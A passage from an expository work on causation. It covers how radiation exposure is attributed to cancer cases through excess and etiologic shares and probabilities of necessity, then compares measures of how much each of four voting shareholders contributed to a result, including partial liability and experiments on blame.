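The worker's case has the same structure as the warehouse case. The dose raised the chance of cancer for everyone who received it, including anyone whose tumor grew from a cell that the radiation never damaged. Knowing how much the chance rose isn't enough to distinguish those people from the rest.

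### Complete sets of components

Epidemiologists often use Kenneth Rothman's model of the different ways a disease can arise. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe it in terms of *sufficient causes* and their *component causes*. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the disease, but would not if any one of them were missing. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Since a disease can have several sufficient causes, a component cause is much like one of Mackie's INUS conditions.

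Suppose the cancer has two sufficient causes: the dose combined with a rare weakness in repairing damaged DNA, and a pair of mutations that have nothing to do with radiation. Among 100,000 people, 100 will get both mutations, and 50 others have the weakness. If nobody receives the dose, 100 people fall ill, compared with 150 if everybody does.

The effect of the dose therefore depends on how common the weakness is. If 100 people outside the mutation group had the weakness instead of 50, the same dose would double the number of cases, although radiation would act on cells as before. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give a real example. The gene for phenylketonuria can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. If everyone ate little phenylalanine, the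 gene would account for almost none of the cases.

Every case caused by a set is attributable to each of the set's components. Each of the 50 extra cancers required both the dose and the weakness, so all 50 are attributable to the dose and all 50 to the weakness. For the same reason, among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the shares of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than 100 percent. If a court made each responsible party pay its own share, a victim could receive more than the total loss.

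In this model, no outcome is really a matter of chance. Each person either will or will not have a complete set, and a figure such as 0.15 percent describes only how common complete sets are.

### The excess share and the probability of necessity

The *excess share* is the proportion of cases among exposed people beyond the number expected without exposure. In our example, it is (150 − 100)/150, or one third. We need further assumptions to conclude from this that the worker's cancer had a one in three chance of being due to the dose. Judea Pearl's *probabilities of causation* show which assumptions conclusions of this kind require.

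Let X be 1 for someone who received the dose and Y be 1 for someone who fell ill. Let Y₁ be the value Y would have if we gave that person the dose, and Y₀ the value it would have if we withheld it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set out the definitions:

- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). This is the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without exposure.
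- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). This is the probability that someone who was unexposed and stayed well would have fallen ill with exposure.

To calculate them, we can sort people into four kinds.

| Kind of person | Ill without the dose? | Ill with the dose? | Number per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill either way | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| Ill only with the dose | No | Yes | 50 |
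| Ill only without the dose | Yes | No | 0 |
| Well either way | No | No | 99,850 |

The numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is no *confounding*, which here means the exposed and unexposed groups contain the same mix of people. This would be false if, for instance, the exposed workers also smoked more. The second is *monotonicity*, which means exposure never protects anyone, so the third row contains nobody. The 100 cases in the unexposed group must then be people who fall ill with or without the dose. The exposed group also contains 100 such people, so its other 50 cases are people who fall ill only with the dose.

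Of the 150 exposed people who fell ill, 50 would have stayed well without the dose, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 50/150, or one third. Of the 99,900 unexposed people who stayed well, 50 would have fallen ill with the dose, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 50/99,900, or about 0.0005. The dose had a fair chance of being necessary for the worker's cancer but was very unlikely to make a healthy person ill.

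Without monotonicity, PN can be anywhere from one third to 1. At the upper extreme, the dose protects all 100 people who would otherwise have fallen ill and gives cancer to 150 others. The unexposed group would still have 100 cases and the exposed group 150, so counting cases cannot rule this out.

The figure also changes if the chance is genuine. Suppose that everyone is alike and no hidden factor affects who falls ill. According to Watson and Beckers, PN is then the probability that an unexposed person stays well, which is 0.999. We can infer nothing from the worker's illness about what would have happened without the dose, so her chance of cancer without it would have been 0.001, the same as an unexposed person's. They also consider the intermediate assumption that the dose never lowers anyone's *chance* of illness. On our figures, PN can then be anywhere from one third to about 0.9993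 by their formula.

The probability of necessity (PN) is 0.999 mostly because the cancer is rare. In a model of this kind that listed the dose among the things on which cancer depends, PN would be 0.999 even if the dose had no effect on the risk. A high PN is therefore not enough to show that the dose contributed to the cancer.

A low probability of necessity (PN) does not show that an event didn't contribute to an outcome. PN is a probabilistic version of the but-for test, and it is 0 for each of the seven polluters because the injury would certainly have happened without any one of them. PN also does not depend on which process produced the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives the example of a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, but the bank turns her down without looking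 at her score. Judged by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, her credit is about as responsible as her gender, though it played no part in the decision.

### Cancers that came early

The excess share can also miss cases in which the exposure affected only the timing of the illness. Greenland and Robins distinguish *excess cases*, which would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure, from *etiologic cases*, to which the exposure contributed. Every excess case is etiologic, but an exposure can also contribute by making someone ill sooner when they would have become ill within the period anyway.

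They divide the exposed people who fell ill into three groups. The exposure had no effect on A₀ of them. It brought the disease forward for A₁ of them, who would still have fallen ill before the end of the period. The remaining A₂ would not have fallen ill by then without it. So the shares are:

Excess share = A₂ / (A₀ + A₁ + A₂)

Etiologic share = (A₁ + A₂) / (A₀ + A₁ + A₂)

We can find the sum A₀ + A₁ by comparing exposed people with unexposed people, but the comparison doesn't tell us how to divide it. Greenland and Robins imagine military personnel exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when we would expect 18 without the exposure. The excess share is 6/24, or a quarter. If the radiation caused mutations that led to leukemia in six people and did nothing to the others, the etiologic share is also a quarter. But perhaps it "aged"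 everyone by five years, so that each leukemia arrived five years early. If six of the 24 cases occurred in the last five years of the study, those six people would otherwise have developed leukemia after it ended. The excess share is again a quarter, but the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the etiologic share is 1. A larger study would not help us decide between these possibilities.

In our example, A₂ is 50 and A₀ + A₁ is 100. The dose may have contributed to anywhere from only the 50 excess cases to all 150. In the component model, suppose that 80 of the 100 people with both mutations also have the DNA-repair weakness, and that in each of them the dose and the weakness produce the cancer before the mutations would have. The dose then contributed to 130 of the 150 cancers, or 87 percent, while the excess share is still one third.

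The shares can differ by the maximum possible amount. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes two exposed people and their unexposed twins. In one pair, the exposed twin dies during the study and the unexposed twin dies later in the study. Both twins in the other pair survive. One of two people dies in each group, so the excess share is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death among the exposed.

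Greenland and Robins argue that hastening an outcome can count as causing it. In their example, a machine gun kills a soldier at the Somme ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would have killed him ten seconds later. Most people make the same judgment about Suzy's stone.

The example also shows a limit of the etiologic share, which counts losing ten seconds of life the same as losing 70 years. Greenland and Robins therefore often prefer to measure years of life lost. Researchers can estimate the average loss if they have a good comparison group, but estimating the loss for people who fell ill at a particular age again requires strong assumptions about biology.

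### Paying at 50 percent

The US government uses a version of the excess share to decide which nuclear weapons workers to compensate. Under a law passed in 2000, a worker with cancer can receive $150,000 and medical benefits if radiation at work was "at least as likely as not" the cause. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) explain how officials calculate the probability:

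Probability of causation = radiation risk / (baseline risk + radiation risk) × 100%

For our worker, this is 50/(100 + 50), or 33 percent, which is below the threshold. To reach 50 percent, the dose would have to double the risk. A smoker with lung cancer gets a lower figure than a nonsmoker with the same dose. The calculation leaves out workplace chemicals, partly because researchers do not know enough about how they interact with radiation.

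The law requires officials to use the upper 99 percent credibility limit rather than the best estimate. This limit is deliberately high, and the true value is very unlikely to exceed it. If the best estimate for our worker were 33 percent but the evidence was poor enough for the upper limit to reach 50, she would be paid. The rule is generous, but it does not resolve Greenland and Robins's objection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) list the uncertainties in the calculation, such as the size of the dose and the difficulty of applying data from Japanese atomic bomb survivors to Americans, but not uncertainty about how many cancers the radiation merely hastened. With perfect data, the upper limit would fall to 33 percent and our worker would receive nothing, even if the dose had hastened all 150 cancers.

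The program's models account for a worker's age and the time since exposure, so its figure may be closer to a share of the *rate* of illness at a given time than to a share of all cases over a period. Greenland and Robins show that the difficulty remains. An exposure that halved everyone's remaining life could double the death rate, and its share of the rate would then be 50 percent even though it hastened every death. Particular biological assumptions are needed for the share of the rate to match the share of cases that the exposure hastened.

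Whether the program makes a mistake depends on what "caused" means. If it means that the worker would not otherwise have had cancer by that age, the excess share is a reasonable estimate of the probability of causation, provided there is no confounding and radiation has no protective effect. The National Academies' *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008) takes this approach after stating its assumption that exposure only adds cases that would not otherwise have occurred. But *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the illness would have happened later without it, and describes confusing the probabilities under these two meanings as a common fallacy. Under the courts' meaning, the program may refuse workers whose cancers the radiation probably hastened.

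The error is worse if officials treat a figure below 50 percent as proof that radiation played no part. The law firm Stephens & Stephens complains that they do this when judging whether radiation contributed to an illness alongside other hazards such as asbestos. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smoking and lung cancer, gives a better rule. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, it was probably a cause of a typical exposed person's illness. If it raises the risk by less, the figures alone do not settle the question, because they give only a lower bound on the probability that the exposure was a cause.

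Still, Greenland and Robins show only that radiation might have contributed to most of the 150 cancers. A program has to decide claims somehow, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation*, regard the calculation as a reasonable method. One alternative is to pay everyone in proportion to the probability. Giving $50,000 to each of the 150 people would cost the same as giving $150,000 to the 50 excess cases, but if the dose harmed all 150, each would receive only a third of what they were due. The department received a proposal for such payments and replied that the law did not allow them.

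Another option is to presume causation, as the federal program already does for certain groups of workers with listed cancers. Washington State passed a similar law in 2018 for workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has since spent nearly $12 million fighting workers' claims. A presumption avoids calculating a misleading probability, but it will also cover some people whose cancers were unrelated to their work.

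### Equations that leave the outcome open

The definitions of actual causation in earlier sections assume that a model's equations fix the outcome once we know the outside factors. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, removes this assumption by allowing an equation to give a set of possible values. Let D be 1 if the worker receives the dose and C be 1 if she develops cancer. The simplest model has the equation

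C ∈ {0, 1}, whether D is 0 or 1.

To work out what would have happened without the dose, we keep every result whose inputs stay as they actually were and leave the others open. An outcome depends on an event if the outcome *might* have been different without the event. C might have been 0 without the dose, so the worker's cancer depends on the dose.

This test is easy to pass. The model contains no probabilities, so the test gives the same result for a dose that multiplied the risk by a thousand as for one that barely changed it. Beckers plans to add probabilities in later work. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that Beckers's treatment of "what would have happened" may be close to Lewis's, but argues that a different treatment is needed for causal statements to keep their predictive power.

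Suzy's throw would still not count as a cause under this kind of dependence, because Billy's stone would certainly have broken the bottle without it. Beckers therefore also considers simplified models, in which we delete some links between variables and leave open whatever those links would have settled. We may delete a link only if the remaining inputs still guarantee what actually happened. An event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in the original model or in some simplified one.

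If we delete the link from Billy's hit to the bottle, the bottle breaks if Suzy's stone hits it and otherwise may or may not break. Without her throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the only links we may delete are the ones that connect his throw to the bottle. We can delete the link from Baker's push to the car, since Able and Charlie are enough to move it. The car might then have stayed where it was without Able's push, so his push is a cause. The same reasoning applies to Baker and Charlie.

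The method also gives a better answer than Lewis's about outcomes that a different process produced. Let R be 1 if radiation damage produces a tumor and S be 1 if something else does:

R ∈ {0, 1} if D = 1, and R = 0 if D = 0

S ∈ {0, 1}

C = max(R, S)

Suppose that S is 1 and R is 0. Removing the dose changes neither value, so the dose is not a cause, even though it raised the chance of cancer. By the same reasoning, Ann did not destroy the warehouse. If R is 1, the dose is a cause, even if S is also 1, because we can delete the link from S.

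*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects that it is unclear how models like Beckers's could represent some features of processes that unfold over time, and it uses a logic of actions instead. Timing matters in the worker's case, and the equations above do not record whether the radiation made her ill sooner. We could add variables for whether she had cancer at each age. But to apply either model to her, we would also need evidence about what started her tumor, which the figures of 100 and 150 cases do not provide.

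## Four shareholders: measuring how much each contributed

It was hard to tell whether the radiation dose contributed to the worker's cancer at all. Even when people agree that several events contributed to an outcome, they can disagree about how much each did. For example, in a company with four shareholders, A holds 40 percent of the shares, B 30, C 20 and D 10. A motion needs 51 percent to pass, and all four vote yes.

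No vote was necessary, since the other three shareholders held 60 percent even without A, the largest. Nor was any vote sufficient alone, since even A's fell 11 points short. The minimal sufficient sets are AB (the votes of A and B together), AC and BCD. Each vote belongs to at least one of these sets, so all four were causes under Wright's NESS test.

The size of a shareholding reflects how much each person put in, which may differ from how much their vote contributed to the result. B holds more than C, for example, but their votes could do exactly the same things. Each could pass the motion with A's help, and without A each needed all the others.

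### Counting the sets that need a vote

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, build a measure from the NESS test. A vote either is or isn't necessary to a particular sufficient set, but one vote may be necessary to more sufficient sets than another, and we can count those sets.

They count every *critically sufficient* set, one that is enough for the outcome and has at least one necessary member. The set ABD, for example, holds 80 percent. It would be insufficient without A or without B, but not without D, so it counts for A and B only. There are seven sufficient sets in all.

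| Sufficient set | Percent of shares | Necessary members |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 70 | A, B |
| AC | 60 | A, C |
| ABC | 90 | A |
| ABD | 80 | A, B |
| ACD | 70 | A, C |
| BCD | 60 | B, C, D |
| ABCD | 100 | None |

A appears five times in the last column, B and C three times each, and D once. Dividing by the total of 12 gives contributions of 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. In general, if #Cᵢ is the number of sets in which contributor i is necessary, the contribution of i is

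#Cᵢ / (#C₁ + #C₂ + … + #Cₙ).

If we counted only minimal sets, as Manfred Holler's index does, A, B and C would get 2/7 each and D 1/7. Braham and van Hees reject this method because of cases like this one. A committee of five passes a motion if member 1 votes yes or if at least three of the other four do, and everyone votes yes. Member 1 belongs to one minimal set and each of the others to three, so member 1 gets 1/13 and the others 3/13 each. Yet member 1 can pass the motion alone, which would take at least three of the others. Counting all the critically sufficient sets gives member 1 11/23 and each of the others 3/23. Counting only minimal sets has a milder form of the same fault in the shareholder case, where it ranks A no higher than C.

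Counting critically sufficient sets generalizes the *Penrose-Banzhaf index*, a measure of voting power. Power depends on what voters could do under the rules, whereas Braham and van Hees count only sets of actions that people actually took. If D had voted no, D's power would have been the same, but D would have contributed nothing to the motion's passing. A's contribution would then have been 3/5, and B's and C's 1/5 each.

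A rival measure of power, the *Shapley-Shubik index*, gives the same answer for our motion. If the shareholders say yes one at a time, in a random order, each person's index is the probability that their yes is the one that brings the total to at least 51 percent. D's yes does this only if B and C have already said yes and A has not, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders. B and C each do it in six orders and A in ten, so A, B, C and D again score 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12.

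This agreement is partly a coincidence. Each entry in the last column of the table corresponds to the orders in which the set's other members speak first, then the necessary member, then everyone else. With four people, there are two such orders for a set of two or three, but six for a set of one or four. No set of one or four has a necessary member here, so every entry has equal weight. If the motion had needed 61 percent, A would have been necessary to the full set of four. The two indices would then have differed, with a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10, and a Shapley-Shubik index of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

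Braham and van Hees doubt that the Shapley-Shubik index suits causation. Shapley assumes, among other things, that when two games are combined, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two. But a combination of two situations may have an entirely different causal structure, so they see no reason to expect contributions to add up this way.

Braham and van Hees's own measure uses only the voting rule and a record of who voted yes. It shows how often each vote was necessary across the groups of yes votes that were large enough to pass the motion. The measure is less informative when there was only one such group. Suppose that two voters with 35 and 20 percent support a motion that needs 51, and everyone else opposes it. Each supporter gets 1/2, although one has more votes. If a voter with 15 percent joins them, that voter gets 0, because the first two can pass the motion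 without the newcomer and neither can pass it with only the newcomer. Braham and van Hees accept that such a person may still be to blame for a harmful result, having avoided contributing only by luck.

They also warn against reading a share of causation as a share of responsibility. In their example, soldiers must obey the highest-ranking officer present when orders conflict. A junior officer orders the execution of a prisoner while a senior officer stands by in silence. The execution required both the order and the silence, so each officer's share of causation is 1/2, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible.

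Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is the same for all four shareholders. It depends on the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make a shareholder's vote pivotal. If A had voted no, each of the others would have been pivotal, and if B had voted no, A would have been. One change is enough for everyone, so each degree is 1/2. A could have become pivotal through a change in any one of the other votes, and D only through a change in A's, but the number of ways to make a vote pivotal doesn't affect the degree.

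### How close was each vote to being enough?

In a doctoral thesis, Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, proposes comparing how close each cause came to being sufficient by itself. Suppose that C₁ to Cₙ together caused an outcome E, with none of them redundant. Then the contribution of Cᵢ is

P(E | Cᵢ) / [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)],

where P(E | Cᵢ) is the chance of the outcome given that cause and the background conditions. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, illustrate the formula with a car crash that took both a drunk driver and a rainstorm. If the chance of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the rain about 0.18. Braham and van Hees's measure gives each of them 1/2, because both were necessary to the only sufficient set.

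To apply the formula to the shareholders, we need the probability of each vote. For simplicity, we can treat each of the other votes as a fair coin toss. If A votes yes, the motion passes unless B and C both vote no, so its chance of passing is 6/8. If B votes yes, the motion passes if A also votes yes, or if both C and D do, so its chance is 5/8. The same is true for C. If D votes yes, at least two of the other three must also vote yes, so the chance is 4/8.

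Kaiserman applies the formula separately to each minimal sufficient set. In AB, A contributed (6/8)/(6/8 + 5/8), or 6/11, and B contributed 5/11. The figures for AC are the same, with C in B's place. In BCD, B and C contributed 5/14 each and D contributed 4/14. So B made two different contributions to the same result, 5/11 as part of AB and 5/14 as part of BCD.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the other votes were coin tosses. Suppose instead that each had a 90 percent chance of being a yes, with the same rules and the same actual votes. The chance of passing is then 0.99 given A's yes and 0.981 given B's, so within AB they contributed 50.2 and 49.8 percent, and A's advantage almost disappears. Dividing by the sum therefore doesn't completely cancel the effect of how likely the outcome was anyway, although Kaiserman argues that it does.

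A shareholder's contribution also depends on how much their vote influences the others. Suppose that A, B and C each tend to follow D, voting the same way three times out of four. Making D vote yes would then give the motion a 27/32 chance of passing, while making A vote yes would give it only a 22/32 chance. D's contribution within BCD rises from 29 to 42 percent. Kaiserman thinks contributions should change in this way when one person's vote affects the others, but not when the votes are merely correlated, as when committee members vote yes more often in summer because good weather improves their mood. Kaiserman therefore revises the formula to use the chance of the outcome if an outside intervention, such as a threat, made the person vote yes.

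The measure estimates how much each cause could be expected to achieve if the others were not guaranteed, which is a reasonable thing to ask. But a cause's score can depend on things that did not happen. Beebee and Kaiserman discuss a driver who takes ammunition to the front line. If many other drivers were ready to take over, the driver probably contributed little, but a lone volunteer might have contributed a lot. They accept that two people doing the same job can therefore contribute very different amounts. This is odd if we want to measure what the driver actually did, since the unused drivers never moved any ammunition.

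### How close was each vote to being necessary?

We can also compare the votes by how likely the motion would be to fail if one shareholder voted no and the other three decided by coin toss. If A votes no, the motion passes only if the other three all vote yes, so it has a 7/8 chance of failing. If B votes no, both A and C must vote yes for it to pass, so the chance of failing is 6/8. The chance is also 6/8 if C votes no. If D votes no, the motion still passes if A and at least one of B and C vote yes, so the chance of failing is 5/8.

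Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, measures causes by the difference they made. The *causal strength* of a cause is

y_A − y_C,

where y_A is the level of the outcome with the actual cause and y_C is the level with a specified alternative. Either level may be a probability. All the background conditions stay the same, as in a controlled experiment.

If we take the chance of passing as the outcome, A's causal strength is 6/8 − 1/8, or 5/8, and the strengths of B, C and D are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The numerators match Braham and van Hees's count. For each shareholder, the other three can vote in eight equally likely ways, and the shareholder's strength is the proportion of those ways in which their vote decides the result.

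Northcott has a second formula, for *explanatory strength*. It adds the chance of the actual outcome given the actual cause to the chance of an alternative outcome given the alternative cause:

pr(y_A\* | x_A and W) + pr(y_C\* | x_C and W).

Here x_A and x_C are the actual and alternative causes, y_A\* and y_C\* are the actual and alternative outcomes, and W is the background. A's score is the 6/8 chance of passing if A votes yes plus the 7/8 chance of failing if A votes no, or 13/8. B and C each get 11/8, and D gets 9/8. The maximum score is 2, and a cause that explains nothing normally gets 1.

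However, Northcott's method keeps the background as it actually was instead of using coin tosses. The other shareholders voted yes, so the motion passes with or without any one vote. Every causal strength is then 1 − 1 = 0, and every explanatory strength is 1. Like the but-for test, the method shows no contribution when there are more votes than the motion needs.

It gives more informative answers to other questions about the same meeting. If the outcome is the percentage of shares in favor, the causal strengths are 40, 30, 20 and 10. If we ask why the motion passed unanimously rather than by a smaller majority, every vote has an explanatory strength of 2, because changing any one vote would have made the majority smaller. Northcott thinks people often make the mistake of arguing about which cause mattered most without first agreeing on what they are trying to explain.

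Northcott also denies that a larger force must have a larger share of the credit. At the Battle of Waterloo, neither the British nor the Prussians could have defeated Napoleon alone, so each army had a causal strength of 1, whatever its size. Because those strengths add up to 2 for a single victory, Northcott objects to Braham and van Hees's assumption that there is a fixed total of causal credit to divide. A fixed total is more useful for dividing a bill, but the objection is a good one if we want to explain a result, since two causes can both have made all the difference.

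The table gives the results for the shareholders. "Tossed" means we treat the other votes as fair coin tosses, and "as cast" means we keep them as they were.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Braham and van Hees | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Minimal sets only | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
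| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of passing given a yes, tossed | 6/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 |
| Kaiserman, within AB | 6/11 | 5/11 | – | – |
| Kaiserman, within AC | 6/11 | – | 5/11 | – |
| Kaiserman, within BCD | – | 5/14 | 5/14 | 4/14 |
| Chance of failing given a no, tossed | 7/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 |
| Northcott, causal strength, tossed | 5/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Northcott, causal strength, as cast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
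| Northcott, explanatory strength, tossed | 13/8 | 11/8 | 11/8 | 9/8 |
| Northcott, explanatory strength, as cast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Who counts as one contributor?

All these measures require a list of contributors, and a different list can change the results. Suppose that C and D put their shares into a single company, which votes yes with their combined 30 percent. Now any two of the three voters can pass the motion, so Braham and van Hees's measure gives each of them 1/3. The combined contribution of C and D is still 1/3 (previously 4/12), but A's falls from 5/12 to 1/3 and B's rises from 3/12 to 1/3, although neither A nor B did anything differently.

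Braham and van Hees noticed a similar problem with pollution. Three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would kill all the fish, so each firm gets a score of 1/3. If Firm 1 takes over Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins, there are only two firms, and each gets 1/2. The same toxins still enter the river, so we would expect Firm 1 to get 2/3. Braham and van Hees get this answer by scoring each action as if a different person had performed it, then adding up the scores of each firm's actions.

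They treat quantities in the same way. Suppose that Firm 1 dumps two liters of a toxin, Firm 2 dumps half a liter, and one liter is enough to kill the fish. If each firm's dumping is a single action, Firm 1's is sufficient alone and Firm 2's contributes nothing. If we divide the toxin into five half-liter units, any two are enough, so each unit contributes 1/5, including the one from Firm 2. Wright's test counts the smaller of two polluters as a cause by dividing the toxin in this way.

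If we divide the votes into 100 equal blocks, the shareholders' contributions become 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which match their shareholdings and distinguish B from C. Dividing the toxin seems right because each half liter has its own effect on the water, but dividing the votes is less clearly right. A shareholder who casts all their votes together performs one action, but a fund manager might cast separate blocks for different clients. The measure doesn't determine which description to use.

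A related problem is that adding contributors can reduce the credit each one gets. The University of Bern's *Graded Causation* project notes that existing theories typically have this consequence when an outcome is overdetermined, and that this seems wrong if responsibility follows causal contribution. A polluter should not become less responsible just because another joined in.

Some measures have this problem more than others. In a threshold case with n equal contributors and threshold k, Braham and van Hees give each contributor 1/n. Kaiserman's formula gives each 1/k, since the k members of a minimal set came equally close to being sufficient. For the seven polluters, these shares are 1/7 and 1/5, while the degree of responsibility is 1/3. If an eighth polluter joins and five are still enough, Braham and van Hees's figure falls to 1/8 and the degree of responsibility to 1/4, but Kaiserman's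 figure stays at 1/5. This is an advantage when deciding what each polluter owes.

### Partial liability

Courts usually hold a defendant liable for all of a victim's loss or for none of it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that people should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. He assumes that tort law exists to correct wrongs between particular people, rather than to punish anyone or to share out losses from misfortune.

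In the thesis's example, two companies carelessly keep outdated equipment. Each company's equipment starts a small fire that would have died out alone, but the fires merge and burn down a woman's house. Under the traditional rule, she can claim all her losses from either company. If one company contributed 40 percent by Kaiserman's formula, he would let her claim at most 40 percent of her losses from it.

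Suppose the four shareholders carelessly vote to keep dangerous equipment, which then injures an employee and causes a loss of $77,000. B contributed 5/11 as part of AB but only 5/14 as part of BCD. Kaiserman would use the larger figure. Adding the two would count the same injury twice, and averaging them could let someone owe less by doing more harm. Someone who gives a victim a fatal dose of poison and also helps another attacker fatally shoot the victim should not owe less than if the poison had been the only attack.

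So the employee could claim up to $42,000 from A, $35,000 each from B and C, and $22,000 from D. These limits add up to $134,000, but the employee can collect only $77,000 in total. The employee is sure to recover the full amount if the shareholders who can pay held enough shares together to pass the motion. If only A and D have money, they owe at most $64,000, which leaves the employee $13,000 short. Under the traditional rule, A alone would have to pay the full $77,000.

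Kaiserman agrees that such a shortfall is unjust but thinks the state should make it up, because A's wrongdoing does not explain why A in particular should pay what the others owe. This reply is consistent with Kaiserman's view of tort law, but it does not help an employee in a country with no public compensation. Kaiserman concedes that in an imperfect world it may be better to keep a less coherent system.

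The employee could also recover everything from A and B, leaving C and D with nothing to pay. Kaiserman holds that a wrongdoer who has compensated the victim has no claim against the others, because they did not wrong the one who paid, and that punishing them is a job for the criminal law. Who pays therefore depends on whom the employee chooses to sue, which weakens the link between payment and contribution.

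People might also try to use partial liability to reduce what they owe. Kaiserman imagines two people who want to kill a man and agree to give him one wound each, so that neither wound is fatal alone. We could treat the pair as a single agent that is fully liable for the death. We would need to treat the shareholders similarly if they had divided their shares among relatives to make each vote less important.

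Kaiserman sees signs that the law is already moving toward partial liability. Australia introduced laws in the early 2000s that limit a defendant's payment to the share of the loss a court considers just, given the defendant's responsibility. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Paroline v. United States* (2014) when it ordered a defendant to pay a share of the loss. But courts often consider blame as well as causation, which Kaiserman would not allow. On his view, even if D alone had known that the equipment was dangerous, D would owe at most $22,000.

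A court that used Kaiserman's formula would also have to decide how likely the other shareholders were to vote yes. If each had a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the limit would be $42,000 for A and $22,000 for D. If each had a 90 percent chance, A's limit would fall to about $38,700 and D's would rise to about $25,500, even though the actual votes were the same.

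## Team contests: how people judge contributors who were not needed

The measures of contribution give different results for the four shareholders. Psychologists have tested which measures match people's judgments, often using invented team games whose rules make clear which contributions were necessary. Participants in these experiments rated each contributor on a scale, rather than saying whether a factor caused an outcome, as Macleod's survey participants did.

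In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each join a team with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, the participant had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, then saw all four answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. For one group of participants, the team won if at least one player got exactly the right answer. For a second group, every answer had to be within two of the right number. For a third, the four errors could add up to no more than six.

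When one right answer is enough, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 for a player who succeeds alone and 1/3 for each of three who succeed. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reanalyzed people's ratings and found that they moved in the same direction, with a successful player getting less credit as more teammates succeeded.

Across all three rules, the median correlation with individual participants' ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test, and 0.42 for a model based only on each player's accuracy. The degree of responsibility was the best predictor for 52 participants, and accuracy was the best for the other 17. Accuracy affected ratings even when it could not affect the result. For example, if the limit was an error of two, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off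 by three.

A simpler explanation for these results is that people divide responsibility among everyone who succeeded or failed. The players all had the same role, so the two explanations predict much the same pattern.

### Four chefs and a lost contest

*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) gave team members different roles to separate the explanations. In its scenario, four chefs on a television show prepare a meal. A and B each make a starter, C makes the main dish and D makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed.

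Suppose all four dishes fail. A's failure was not necessary for the loss, because the main dish and the dessert also failed, and it was not sufficient by itself, because B's starter could have made up for it. A is therefore a partial cause of the loss in the same sense as Able, whereas C's failure was sufficient by itself.

In the first experiment, 83 education students rated each chef's blame on a seven-point scale. In the second, 61 psychology students used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate players in a computer game with the same structure. The table gives A's average blame rating.

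| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | Blame, first experiment | Blame, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only B | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Only C | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | – | 6.95 |

A got less blame when B succeeded than when C did, as the degree of responsibility predicts. If people simply divided the blame among those who failed, it would not matter which of the two succeeded. The results did not support the prediction that A would get more blame when only C succeeded than when everyone failed, since neither difference was statistically significant.

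The ratings in the second row are surprisingly high. If B's starter succeeded, the team had the starter it needed, so A's failure was not a cause under Wright's test: it is not a necessary element of any set of actual conditions sufficient for the loss. Yet A was still rated 4.46 out of 7. The model tested by Zultan and colleagues gives A some responsibility because A's failure would have decided the outcome if B had failed while C and D succeeded. A simpler possibility is that people blamed A for cooking badly. The experiments asked about blame, so we cannot treat the ratings as a pure measure of causation.

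### More than one way to matter

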